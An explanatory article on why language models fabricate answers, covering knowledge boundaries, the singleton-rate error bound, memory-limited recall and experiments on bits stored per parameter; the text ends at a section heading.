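# What language models do not know, and why they invent answers

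## What it means for a language model to know a fact

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by processing very large amounts of text. They answer many factual questions correctly and invent answers to many others. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes researchers asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and getting three different dates, all wrong. The paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), details a similar test of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. The prompt asked for Kalai's birthday and added "If you know, just respond with DD-MM". In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

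### Parameters and training

DeepSeek-V3 consists of some 600 billion numbers, called parameters or weights, and has no list of birthdays to consult. The parameters are used to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the". To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, so asking for the same birthday three times can easily produce three different dates if the probability is spread over many of them. The answer will hardly change if one date is much more probable than the rest.

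During pretraining, a program runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters step by step, giving more probability to the word that actually came next. The result is a base model. OpenAI points out that nothing in this process marks a statement as true or false, and the model gets only examples of fluent writing. The form of an answer is far easier to learn than its content. From thousands of sentences about other people, the model can learn that "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" continues with a date, even if Kalai's own birth date appears nowhere in the text.

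Everything developers then do to the base model is called post-training. They fine-tune it on example answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Post-training turns a program that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions. It also gives developers a chance to teach abstention, which means declining to answer when the model lacks the fact.

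A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its parameters, without a search engine or a document to read. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none of them searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave another title and said the work was done at Harvard in 2005, while Llama, Meta's model, gave a third title and said MIT in 2007. The dissertation dates from 2001, and no chatbot got the title or the year right. A search might have found the answer, but the question would then have tested the chatbots' ability to find and read a page.

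### What a model keeps of its text

A language model is much smaller than the text it learns from. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well small models answer clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, describes a model with 14 billion parameters that fits in a 9-gigabyte file and was trained on 18 trillion tokens of text. That is a reduction of roughly 8,000 to 1, which leaves about 0.004 bits of the file for each token. The file is therefore a lossy summary of the text, meaning that much of the original cannot be recovered from it, as with a compressed photograph.

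Regularities survive such a reduction well, because one rule of spelling or grammar serves millions of sentences, but no rule predicts a birthday. OpenAI compares this to pet photographs. Given enough labelled pictures, a program will learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures will let it work out a pet's birthday from its face. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) defines a fact as a link between an entity, an attribute and a value, and calls it incompressible if nobody could derive the value from other facts or from regularities in language. For example, common sense narrows the year an institution was founded to about 500 candidates, but singling out the right one still takes about nine bits of information (2⁹ is 512). By the same arithmetic, the day and month of a birthday take log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, and a model has to store those bits to know Kalai's birthday.

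*FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying memorization, distinguishes verbatim memorization, where a model reproduces a run of training text exactly, from factual memorization, where it gives the same content in different words. Models very often acquire facts without memorizing any document that contains them. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, accepts that a model that has memorized a sentence has also memorized the fact in it, though in a low-level form. Such a model might complete a line from an obituary when given its opening words but fail when asked what year the person was born.

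*FictionalQA* also describes stylistic memorization, in which a model reproduces the surface form of a training text with different content. The invented dissertation titles look much like this. Each is worded like a real computer science title but attached to the wrong person.

### The knowledge boundary

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between facts that it can reliably state from its parameters and facts that it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) draws a similar line between questions that a model can answer confidently and accurately and questions that it cannot. "Reliably" has to be defined with a number, because a single right answer may be luck. A blind guess is right once in 365 tries for a birthday and half the time for a yes-or-no question.

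In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked each question eight times. They called a fact known if at least 75% of the valid answers were right, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. They tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure, with separate questions in Arabic and English. Depending on the model and the language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown. The boundary between known and unknown facts is not sharp. When the researchers drew fresh answers from the same model, only 59.6% of the weak facts kept their label, compared with 98.9% of the unknown ones.

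Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey of this research, distinguish three boundaries, nested one inside another:

- **The universal boundary** encloses everything that humans know and can express as questions and answers. The winner of the 2024 US presidential election lies inside it, even though a model with older training text may answer "Joe Biden". The date on which Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars lies outside, because there is no such date.
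- **The parametric boundary** encloses what a particular model holds in its parameters, so that at least one way of asking brings out the right answer. In the survey's example, a passage of misinformation leads a model to agree that the earth is flat. Asked to think step by step, the same model answers correctly, so the knowledge was there.
- **The outward boundary** encloses what the model gets right under every wording that researchers have tried. The shape of the earth would fall inside it for a model that gave the right answer both to the bare question and after the misinformation.

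Formally, let *Q* be the set of all question-and-answer pairs (*q*, *a*) that express a piece of knowledge, and let *Q̂* be the smaller set that researchers test. The knowledge is inside the outward boundary if the model's probability *P*(*a* | *q*) exceeds a threshold ε for every pair in *Q̂*. It is inside the parametric boundary if the probability exceeds ε for at least one pair in *Q*.

One success can place a fact inside the parametric boundary (luck aside), but no number of failures can place it outside, because *Q* has no end and the next wording might work. Experiments on a model's answers therefore measure the outward boundary, and researchers have to infer the parametric one. Li and colleagues also concede that they have no formal definition of knowledge itself, only of the questions and answers that express it. This matters little for birthdays and founding years, but it matters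 more for a concept or a skill, where it is hard to say which questions belong in the set.

### Three ways for a fact to be missing

A fact may be missing because of a gap in coverage, meaning that it was never in the training text. It may concern an event after the training cutoff, the date after which developers collected no more text. The developers may have left out the copyrighted book that reports it, or nobody may ever have published it, as with the birthdays of most private people. Since a fact, by definition, does not follow from general patterns, a larger model trained on the same text would not know it either.

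The fact may instead have been in the text without the model storing it. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates the two cases with a simplified model of memory. Suppose a model sees *M* unrelated facts, each with *K* possible answers, and has *B* bits to store them. Recording one answer takes log₂ *K* bits. If the model has fewer bits than that per fact (*B*/*M* < log₂ *K*), it must make some errors even on facts it saw in training. A million birthdays need about 8.5 million bits, so a model with half that much memory will get some of them wrong however long it trains. Real facts are not random like this, and some appear far more often than others. Albert Einstein's birthday appears in the text many times, and models seldom get it wrong, while someone else's may appear only once, in an obituary.

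A model may also store a fact and fail to recall it. For example, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) explain in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model may correctly answer that the rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band first played there. To detect such cases, the researchers give the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer, and ask it either to complete the statement or to answer a question about it. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either task are right. They count it as known only if the model meets the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two that follow the order of the original text and two that reverse it.

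The asymmetry is deliberate, since one correct answer is evidence that a model has stored a fact, but a model that knows the fact should still answer correctly when the wording changes. A passage of about a hundred words could help a model guess, so the researchers tried to prevent this by choosing answers that the passage does not give away and barring the model from reasoning before it responds. By this test, even the strongest models fail to recall a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning first, though they encode nearly all of them.

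The three gaps look alike to a user, because each leaves an ordinary question without a right answer. Aijaz and colleagues argue that their unknown facts are missing rather than hard to recall, because for 91% to 98% of them, none of the eight attempts produced the right answer. But all eight attempts in a given language used the same question, and the models weren't shown the source passage, so a fact they could recall only with the passage would also have counted as unknown. Aijaz and colleagues reply, in effect, that a fact nobody can extract is as good as absent, which is fair from the user's side. The distinction matters more to a developer, because more text or a larger model might fill a gap in coverage or storage, while a failure of recall calls for better post-training or for letting the model reason before it answers.

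### From a gap to a fabrication

None of these gaps produces a false answer unless the model also answers. OpenAI sorts responses to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and a model that lacks the fact can still abstain. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only recites passages from an error-free text. Both fail as models of language, but they show that a model that lacks a fact does not logically have to invent one.

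The Arabic and English questions give some evidence that lacking an answer and admitting it are separate in practice. Llama-3.1, the smallest model in that study, gave answers like "I don't know" to 51.5% of the Arabic questions whose answers it lacked, but to only 5.0% of the English ones. The share of answers it lacked differed far less between the languages, so something besides how much the model doesn't know must determine whether it abstains. One candidate is that tests usually give no credit for abstaining, while a guess might earn some.

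A fabrication is a specific false answer that a model gives as fact when it lacks the true one. In November 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context. Most researchers call such answers hallucinations, but they also use the word for other errors. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right answer is one, and the model needed no fact about the world to find it, since the letters were in the question.

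Two other kinds of wrong answer are easy to confuse with fabrication, but in both the model is recalling something it learned. It may repeat a falsehood from its training text, in which case the error lies in the text. Or it may give an answer that used to be true, like the model that still names Joe Biden. Li and colleagues report that Llama 2, whose training text reached into 2022, tended to answer as if it were 2019. When asked about an election after its cutoff, a model may give an outdated answer by naming the last winner it has on record, or it may fabricate a result.

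Asking the same question several times helps to tell these cases apart. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes fabrication, which it also calls confabulation, as producing arbitrary answers that contradict one another across attempts. Kalai's three birthdays fit that description. A learned falsehood or an outdated answer should stay much the same each time. This test is rough, because general patterns can also make an invented answer stable. A model that knows nothing about a person with a Finnish name might wrongly give Helsinki as the birthplace every time.

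## Mathematical arguments that missing facts become errors

A base model that doesn't know a person's birthday can complete a sentence about it with a date or by saying that the date is unknown. Two mathematical arguments explain why it tends to give a date, usually a wrong one. The older argument is statistical and concerns facts that never appeared in the training text. It holds even for a model with unlimited memory. The newer argument concerns facts that did appear, and it holds even if the text contains every fact that anyone will ask about.

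### Estimating what the text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, begin with arbitrary facts, whose truth nobody can determine from the rest of the text. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but if the same program wrote whole sentences like this one, nearly all of them would be false. In contrast, a statement such as 572 < 120,523 follows from a rule that a program can learn, so there is no statistical reason to expect errors in statements of that kind.

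How often a model will lack an arbitrary fact depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement from the same source gives a fact that has not appeared so far. A good estimate of the missing mass is the share of statements in the text whose fact appears exactly once. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

If one statement is removed at random from the training text, the remaining text still contains the same fact unless the statement was a singleton. The removed statement came from the same source as the next one will, so the share of singletons is a fair estimate of the chance that the next statement will contain a new fact. If 20 million out of 100 million statements about birthdays are singletons, roughly 20% of further statements would give a birthday that the text lacks.

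The singletons are in the text, and a model with enough memory could learn them all. Their number matters only because it indicates how much is missing from the text. Kalai and Vempala guess that about half of all posts about who ate what, and where, might be singletons. Collecting more text might not lower that share, because in many collections with a long tail of rare items, a roughly constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows.

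### From unseen facts to a minimum error rate

Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and this leads a model to make errors where its training text has gaps. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Similarly, if 20% of the statements in a source give birthdays that the model has not seen, a good predictor of that source has to assign about 20% of its probability to such statements. Because the model has not seen the true dates, it spreads that probability over many possible ones. This is sensible for prediction, but when the model generates one of these statements, the birthday it gives is almost always false.

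Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to models that answer prompts and may abstain. In their version, each prompt *c* asks for one fact, such as one person's birthday. Each correct answer is an independent random draw from a set of possible answers, so no pattern connects the correct answers. In the training text, which contains no errors, the response to prompt *c* is the correct answer with probability α*c* and "I don't know" otherwise. Both responses count as valid, so each birthday prompt has 364 possible errors.

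The proof compares writing an answer with an apparently easier task, which is judging whether a given response is valid. Half of the test cases for this task are valid responses, as frequent as they are in the text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors (so 1/364 for a birthday), and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

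error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses to a prompt. If prompts differ in these numbers, the theorem uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it accepts and the probability that those responses have in the text.

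The judge can go wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in writing:

- **It accepts a wrong date.** Each wrong date makes up 1/728 of the test cases for its prompt, since the errors share half of the cases. But the model gives an accepted date a probability of more than 1/364, so it writes this falsehood at least twice as often as the falsehood turns up in the test.
- **It rejects a valid response.** By calibration, the model gives rejected responses about as much total probability as they have in the text. At most two of the rejected responses to a prompt are valid, and the model gives each of those no more than 1/364. Nearly all of the remaining probability must therefore go to errors.

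The judge does no better than chance on a person who is absent from the text. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues imagine that the person's true birthday is drawn after training, which changes nothing because training never depended on it. Whichever dates the judge already accepts, it will misjudge half of that person's cases on average. The misjudgment rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. Doubling this bound gives the missing mass, which the share of singletons estimates.

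### A hundred million statements about birthdays

With the correction terms filled in, the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate and *N* is the number of training statements. If *N* is 100 million and the singleton rate is 20%, the second term is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The third term, which allows for chance variation in the sample, is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46 points. The error rate is therefore at least 18.0% minus δ. The third term is much larger in small samples. It is 12 points at a million statements and 33 points at 100,000, where it exceeds the singleton rate and the formula no longer gives a useful lower bound.

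Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated program whose error rate comes close to this minimum. It stores every answer in the text. For a person whose date is not in the text, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks a date at random. With the same numbers, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the theorem's minimum could not be much higher when δ is zero.

These rates apply when prompts are as frequent as they are in the training text, where celebrities come up repeatedly. About 18 in 100 responses would be wrong, which doesn't mean the model would be wrong about 18 in 100 people. Users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors.

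The argument now depends on δ, and there is good reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all accepted responses by a common factor, then rescale all probabilities so they sum to one. The size of δ equals the steepness of the training loss (the quantity that pretraining minimizes) with respect to this factor, measured where the factor is one. If δ is not zero, a slight change to the factor in the right direction would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with δ close to zero.

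A model could also avoid all errors by answering from memory for everyone in the text and abstaining for everyone else. But it would shift to "I don't know" all the probability that the text gives to the missing birthdays, so its δ would be about 20%, and the bound would disappear. This is why adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the writers of the text did, but they abstained when they lacked a fact themselves, and the model would need to abstain when it lacks the fact.

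Post-training can teach this, but it makes the model less well calibrated. OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, a model from 2023, fit that prediction. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect support, because multiple-choice calibration is not the same as δ.

Poor calibration does not by itself protect a model from error. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's original setting to study a model's innovation rate, which is the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. They assume that true statements are rare and that nothing in the text makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another. If at most one unseen statement in 364 is true, their bound implies, with 95% probability, that at least 94% of the model's innovation rate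 goes to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated. In this setting, the only sure way to avoid error is never to produce a new statement. The assumptions exclude anything that a model could infer, such as a new sum, so the result should not count against generalization itself.

Das and Srivastava also tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from the few before it, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of new outputs closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges only decided whether a text could be a review, which is a poor guide to whether a fact is true.

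### Errors on facts that appear many times

If every fact in a category appears repeatedly, the singleton rate is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate. This fits the observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. Kalai and colleagues also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between errors, singletons and calibration.

References to books and articles fit the theorem less well. Authors want readers to find their work, so a title usually appears on a personal page, in a CV and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few singletons among references, but invented references are among the best-known fabrications. The theorem gives only a minimum rate of fabrication, so it is consistent with these inventions but doesn't explain them.

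Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models. A model of the wrong kind can fail at a task however much text it is trained on. They give the example of the trigram model, popular in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. If both prompts are equally common, it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A modern network gets these pronouns right, but it still stores titles less reliably than a database made from the same text. Kalai and Vempala suggested limited capacity as a possible cause, since the parameters have to hold a great deal besides titles. The second argument makes this suggestion precise.

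### Recall as a list that does not fit in memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, rule out gaps in coverage by assuming a closed world, in which every claim in the training data is true and every other claim counts as false. A perfect model would accept the true claims and reject the rest. The only difficulty is that the model does not have enough memory to store all the true claims.

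Programmers have dealt with this difficulty for decades. A Bloom filter, invented in 1970, is a compact record of a long list. It recognizes everything on the list but also accepts some items that are not on it. Guo and Li generalize this to a model that gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. They write μK for the distribution of scores over true claims and μN for the distribution over false ones. When true claims are a tiny fraction of the plausible ones, the memory needed per fact is

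KL(μK‖μN) = Σ μK(*x*) log₂ [μK(*x*)/μN(*x*)] bits

with the sum running over the possible scores *x*. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if true and false claims get the same spread of scores, which takes no memory at all, and it grows as the two become easier to tell apart.

A construction in the paper shows what the bits are used for. Suppose a random setting of the memory accepts any given claim with probability 1/32. The chance that it accepts all *n* true claims is (1/32)ⁿ, so finding a setting that does means searching through about 32ⁿ of them. Recording which setting it was takes 5*n* bits, or five per fact. The search checks only the true claims, so the chosen setting still accepts one in 32 of the false ones.

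For birthdays, that leaves 364/32, or about 11, wrong dates per person that look exactly like the right one. The example is idealized because the theory treats the 365 dates as unrelated claims and does not use the fact that each person has only one birthday. A table that used this fact could identify the right date with 8.5 bits, while a list that treats the dates separately needs about 10 bits per person to exclude every wrong one.

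Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory has a unique optimum if training penalizes errors by log loss, the usual penalty for probability estimates. The model gives every true claim the same score *x*\*, gives most false claims zero, and gives the remaining fraction *q*\* of false claims *x*\* as well. Forgetting some facts outright is not optimal, because a true claim with a score of zero incurs an infinite penalty. Nor is giving doubtful claims a middling score that a developer could filter out. Giving a wrong date a score that no true date has would require memory to tell the two apart, and a model with that memory does better to give the wrong date zero. The optimum requires log₂(1/*q*\*) bits of memory per fact, which is the five bits of the example when *q*\* is 1/32.

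Guo and Li describe the shared score as high confidence, but its value depends on how training weighs true and false claims. If the average penalty on true claims counts as much as the average penalty on false ones, the best shared score is 1/(1 + *q*\*), or 97% in the birthday example. If each single claim counts equally, with 364 wrong dates for every right one, the best score drops to 1/(1 + 364*q*\*), or 8%, which is the chance of picking the right date out of about twelve candidates. Whatever the shared score is, the wrong candidates have the same score as the right date, so a model that must name a date will be wrong about eleven times in twelve.

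Guo and Li argue that it makes sense to speak of five bits per fact even for models with many billions of parameters, because the memory available for arbitrary facts is much smaller than the model. Training favors patterns that help with a lot of text, such as grammar, and rare facts get the remaining memory.

### Experiments on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction on meaningless "facts", 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to tell these strings from other random strings. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new non-facts. The researchers varied the weight on the facts from a quarter to eight times the weight on the non-facts.

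Most non-facts scored near zero, but in every setting some scored in the same range as the facts. The difference between the two score distributions took only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error levels. Giving the facts more weight improved recall but also moved more non-facts into the high range. Guo and Li therefore recommend more emphasis on rejecting false claims during training.

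The theory is exact only when facts are vanishingly rare, so the researchers also varied the share of possible strings that were facts. When the share was 0.3%, about the same as for birthdays, where one of 365 possible dates is correct, the networks used 12% to 20% more information than the minimum. When it was 30%, they used 40% to 45% more.

A second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters. The researchers froze the parameters and trained a small add-on to recognize 10,000 facts, which were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs were hard to spot because each began with the first four digits of a real one and had a correct check digit. In all twelve runs, the add-on used 14% to 22% more information than the minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but had no measurable effect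 on the final trade-off. In one ISBN run, the add-on held about 3.4 bits per fact. With that much information, even an ideal model would accept roughly one false number in eleven.

These results show that real networks trained in the usual way make errors close to the predicted form. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the networks learned to accept or reject strings and saw labelled false examples throughout training. Pretraining on ordinary text has no such labels, and a chatbot has to write an answer instead of judging one.

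### Whether fabrication is inevitable

The strongest claims of inevitability come from the theory of what programs can compute. In 2024 Ziwei Xu and two colleagues treated the world as a function that assigns one correct answer to every input. Given a series of models, one can define a world in which the correct answer differs from the first model's output on one input, from the second's on another, and so on. They concluded that every model gives infinitely many wrong answers in some such world.

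Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the proof but disputes its relevance. Real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model with enough data and resources could in theory learn them all. The proof also counts "I don't know" as an error, because it differs from the one correct answer. Xu also reports an objection from Suzuki and colleagues that errors on infinitely many inputs may still be extremely rare in use. They prove that the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes, given enough good data and suitable algorithms. Their result does not help with birthdays that nobody ever published, because the necessary data is missing.

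Results in related work on language generation also depend heavily on the assumptions. In this work, an algorithm sees more and more strings from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. If the possible languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on (a countable collection), some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves that for any rate above zero, there is a larger collection for which that rate is the lowest error rate any algorithm can achieve. Unlike a chatbot, which has to respond to the question it gets, these algorithms choose what to produce.

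Bowen Xu thinks fabrication is inevitable for a different reason. An intelligent system has to deal with situations that its experience did not cover, and any generalization may fail. The system could avoid these errors by abstaining whenever it has not seen the answer, but it would then be useless. For example, a model that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x* should be able to work out 1 × 2. The point is fair for arithmetic, but a model loses nothing useful by abstaining when asked for a stranger's birthday.

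OpenAI argues that fabrication is inevitable at most for base models. A system made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and so never fabricate. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their theorem as proof that fabrication is unavoidable.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines the trade-off that remains when a model may abstain, between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions. The paper treats this as a problem of separating two sets. Some pairs of sets are computably inseparable, meaning that any program that tries to tell their members apart will make a mistake or run forever on some input. But a program with enough memory can always separate two finite lists, so this obstacle does not arise for a fixed list of birthdays,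 where only the amount of memory matters.

The database in OpenAI's example has room for all its answers. Guo and Li ask what happens when the room runs out, and here abstention is no longer free, because a model has to recognize which facts it has before it can abstain on the others. If it wrongly rejects a fraction ε of true claims and wrongly accepts a fraction φ of false ones, the memory needed per fact is

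(1 − ε) log₂ [(1 − ε)/φ] + ε log₂ [ε/(1 − φ)] bits

With five bits of memory per birthday, a model that remembers every true birthday accepts about 11 wrong dates per person. If it is allowed to forget 10% of the true birthdays, it accepts about 5 with the same memory. If it is allowed to forget half, it accepts a wrong date for only about one person in eleven. A developer might well prefer this last model, although Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests would give it a lower score.

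Setting a confidence threshold after training cannot beat this trade-off, however elaborate the procedure that produces the score. For a model at the log-loss optimum, a threshold cannot even select a point along the trade-off. The wrong dates that pass have the same score as the true ones, so any threshold that removes the fabrications also removes every fact. Scores in real networks are more spread out, so a stricter threshold can remove some fabrications while also removing some facts.

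Guo and Li conclude that no useful model with limited memory can be completely free of fabrication, but their proof relies on an unlimited supply of plausible false claims. A person has only 364 possible false birthdays, and about ten bits per fact would be enough to exclude them all. The supply of false dissertation titles is practically endless, so the memory needed to reject every one grows without limit, although each additional bit per fact still halves the share that the model wrongly accepts. A search engine or an external database reduces the memory problem more directly, because the facts no longer have to fit in the parameters.

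## Training experiments that measure how many facts a model can hold

Guo and Li's theory gives the amount of memory a fact needs, but not the amount a language model has for facts. Nobody can measure this directly in a chatbot, because its training text holds an unknown number of facts, some repeated thousands of times, and a right answer may be a good guess. Researchers therefore invent facts, train a model on them from scratch and test what it retained. If they draw every fact at random, the model cannot deduce any of them. They also know exactly how much information there was to learn and how often each fact appeared.

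### Biographies of people who never existed

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million imaginary people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. A program picked each birth date from 67,200 possibilities, each birth city from 200, each university from 300, each major from 100 and each employer from 263. Together with a choice of two pronouns, these facts hold 47.6 bits of information per person. The program then wrote the biographies from sentence templates, with 50 wordings per kind of sentence, so a thousand biographies of Anya would almost never repeat a paragraph. Each appearance of a fact during training, in any wording, counts as one exposure.

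To measure what a model had stored, the researchers looked at the probability it gave to the true answers. A model that knows nothing about Anya spreads its probability over all 67,200 dates and has stored nothing. If it has narrowed the date down to two equally likely ones, it has stored about 15 of the 16 bits. For *N* people, the total is

bits stored = *N* log₂(*N*₀/e^*p*₁) + *N* log₂(*S*₀/e^*p*₂)

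where *N*₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's average losses on names and on attributes. If the model knows every attribute, *p*₂ is zero and each person adds the full 47.6 bits. Names count as well, because the model has to learn which of the possible names exist. With 10 million people, that adds log₂ 16, or four bits, per person.

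This measure counts partial knowledge. A model that has stored 8 of the 16 bits in a birth date still has about 260 dates to choose from, so it will almost always name a wrong one.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models that stored the most held between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Models that had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned nearly everything. After only 100 exposures, the peak was about one bit per parameter.

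Capacity stayed near two bits per parameter in many variations of the experiment. The Llama and Mistral designs came close to that figure, and so did GPT-2 without its feed-forward layers, the part of the network that researchers usually credit with storing facts. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, but rounding them to 4 more than halved it. One model with 32 "experts" used less than 9% of its parameters for any one token, yet its capacity per parameter was lower by a factor of only 1.3.

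The models could also recall most of what they had stored. The researchers fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birthday of Anya Briar Forger?", and then asked about the other half. Only in models filled to the limit was accuracy noticeably lower than on the original sentences, by a factor of about 1.2. This recall depended on training with varied wordings of each biography. When each person had only one fixed biography, models still held nearly two bits per parameter, but the same researchers had found earlier that such models could answer almost no questions about what they had memorized.

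### Why other experiments give other figures

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each string contained 704 bits. A trained model can be used to compress strings it has seen, and the researchers measured memorization by the number of bits this saved. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

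The figure is higher partly because a random string contains only information to memorize. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, and Allen-Zhu and Li don't count that learning in their figure. The tests also differed, because Morris and colleagues measured verbatim memorization, or how well a model predicted the exact strings it had seen, while the biography experiments also tested whether a model could answer questions.

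The random strings also came up far more often. Each run had a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so each string in a set of 16,000 came up about 128,000 times. One model saw each string in a set of 4 million only about 500 times, and by the end of training it had memorized about four-fifths as many bits from that set as from the smaller ones. With a set of 8 million, it saw each string about 250 times and memorized just over half as many bits as from the smaller sets.

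*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with random labels and found a much lower figure, 0.78 bits per parameter. All these figures describe what training achieved in a particular setting, and better training might achieve more.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, seem at first to overturn the idea of a fixed number of bits per parameter. They looked for the smallest one-layer network that could memorize a set of random facts without error. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. The width needed, meaning how many numbers represent each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, a width of about 19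 was enough, and the layer itself had 4,617 parameters.

But the network also had a table with a separate row of trainable numbers for each of its 16,640 entities. At a width of 19, the table adds about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so the whole model holds 2.18 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues report between 2.04 and 2.19 for all their larger sets. In another test, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96. With so few rows in the table, the network needed a width of 45 instead of 6. Chatbots have a fixed vocabulary and build most names from several tokens, so the logarithmic rule may not apply to them.

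| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 5.5 billion bits |
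| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, memorized perfectly | 2.04–2.19 | 14–15 billion bits |

Two bits per parameter is the most relevant figure for facts that a model should be able to state. However, applying it to large models is an extrapolation, because the largest model Allen-Zhu and Li tested had half a billion parameters.

### Real facts and the size of Wikidata

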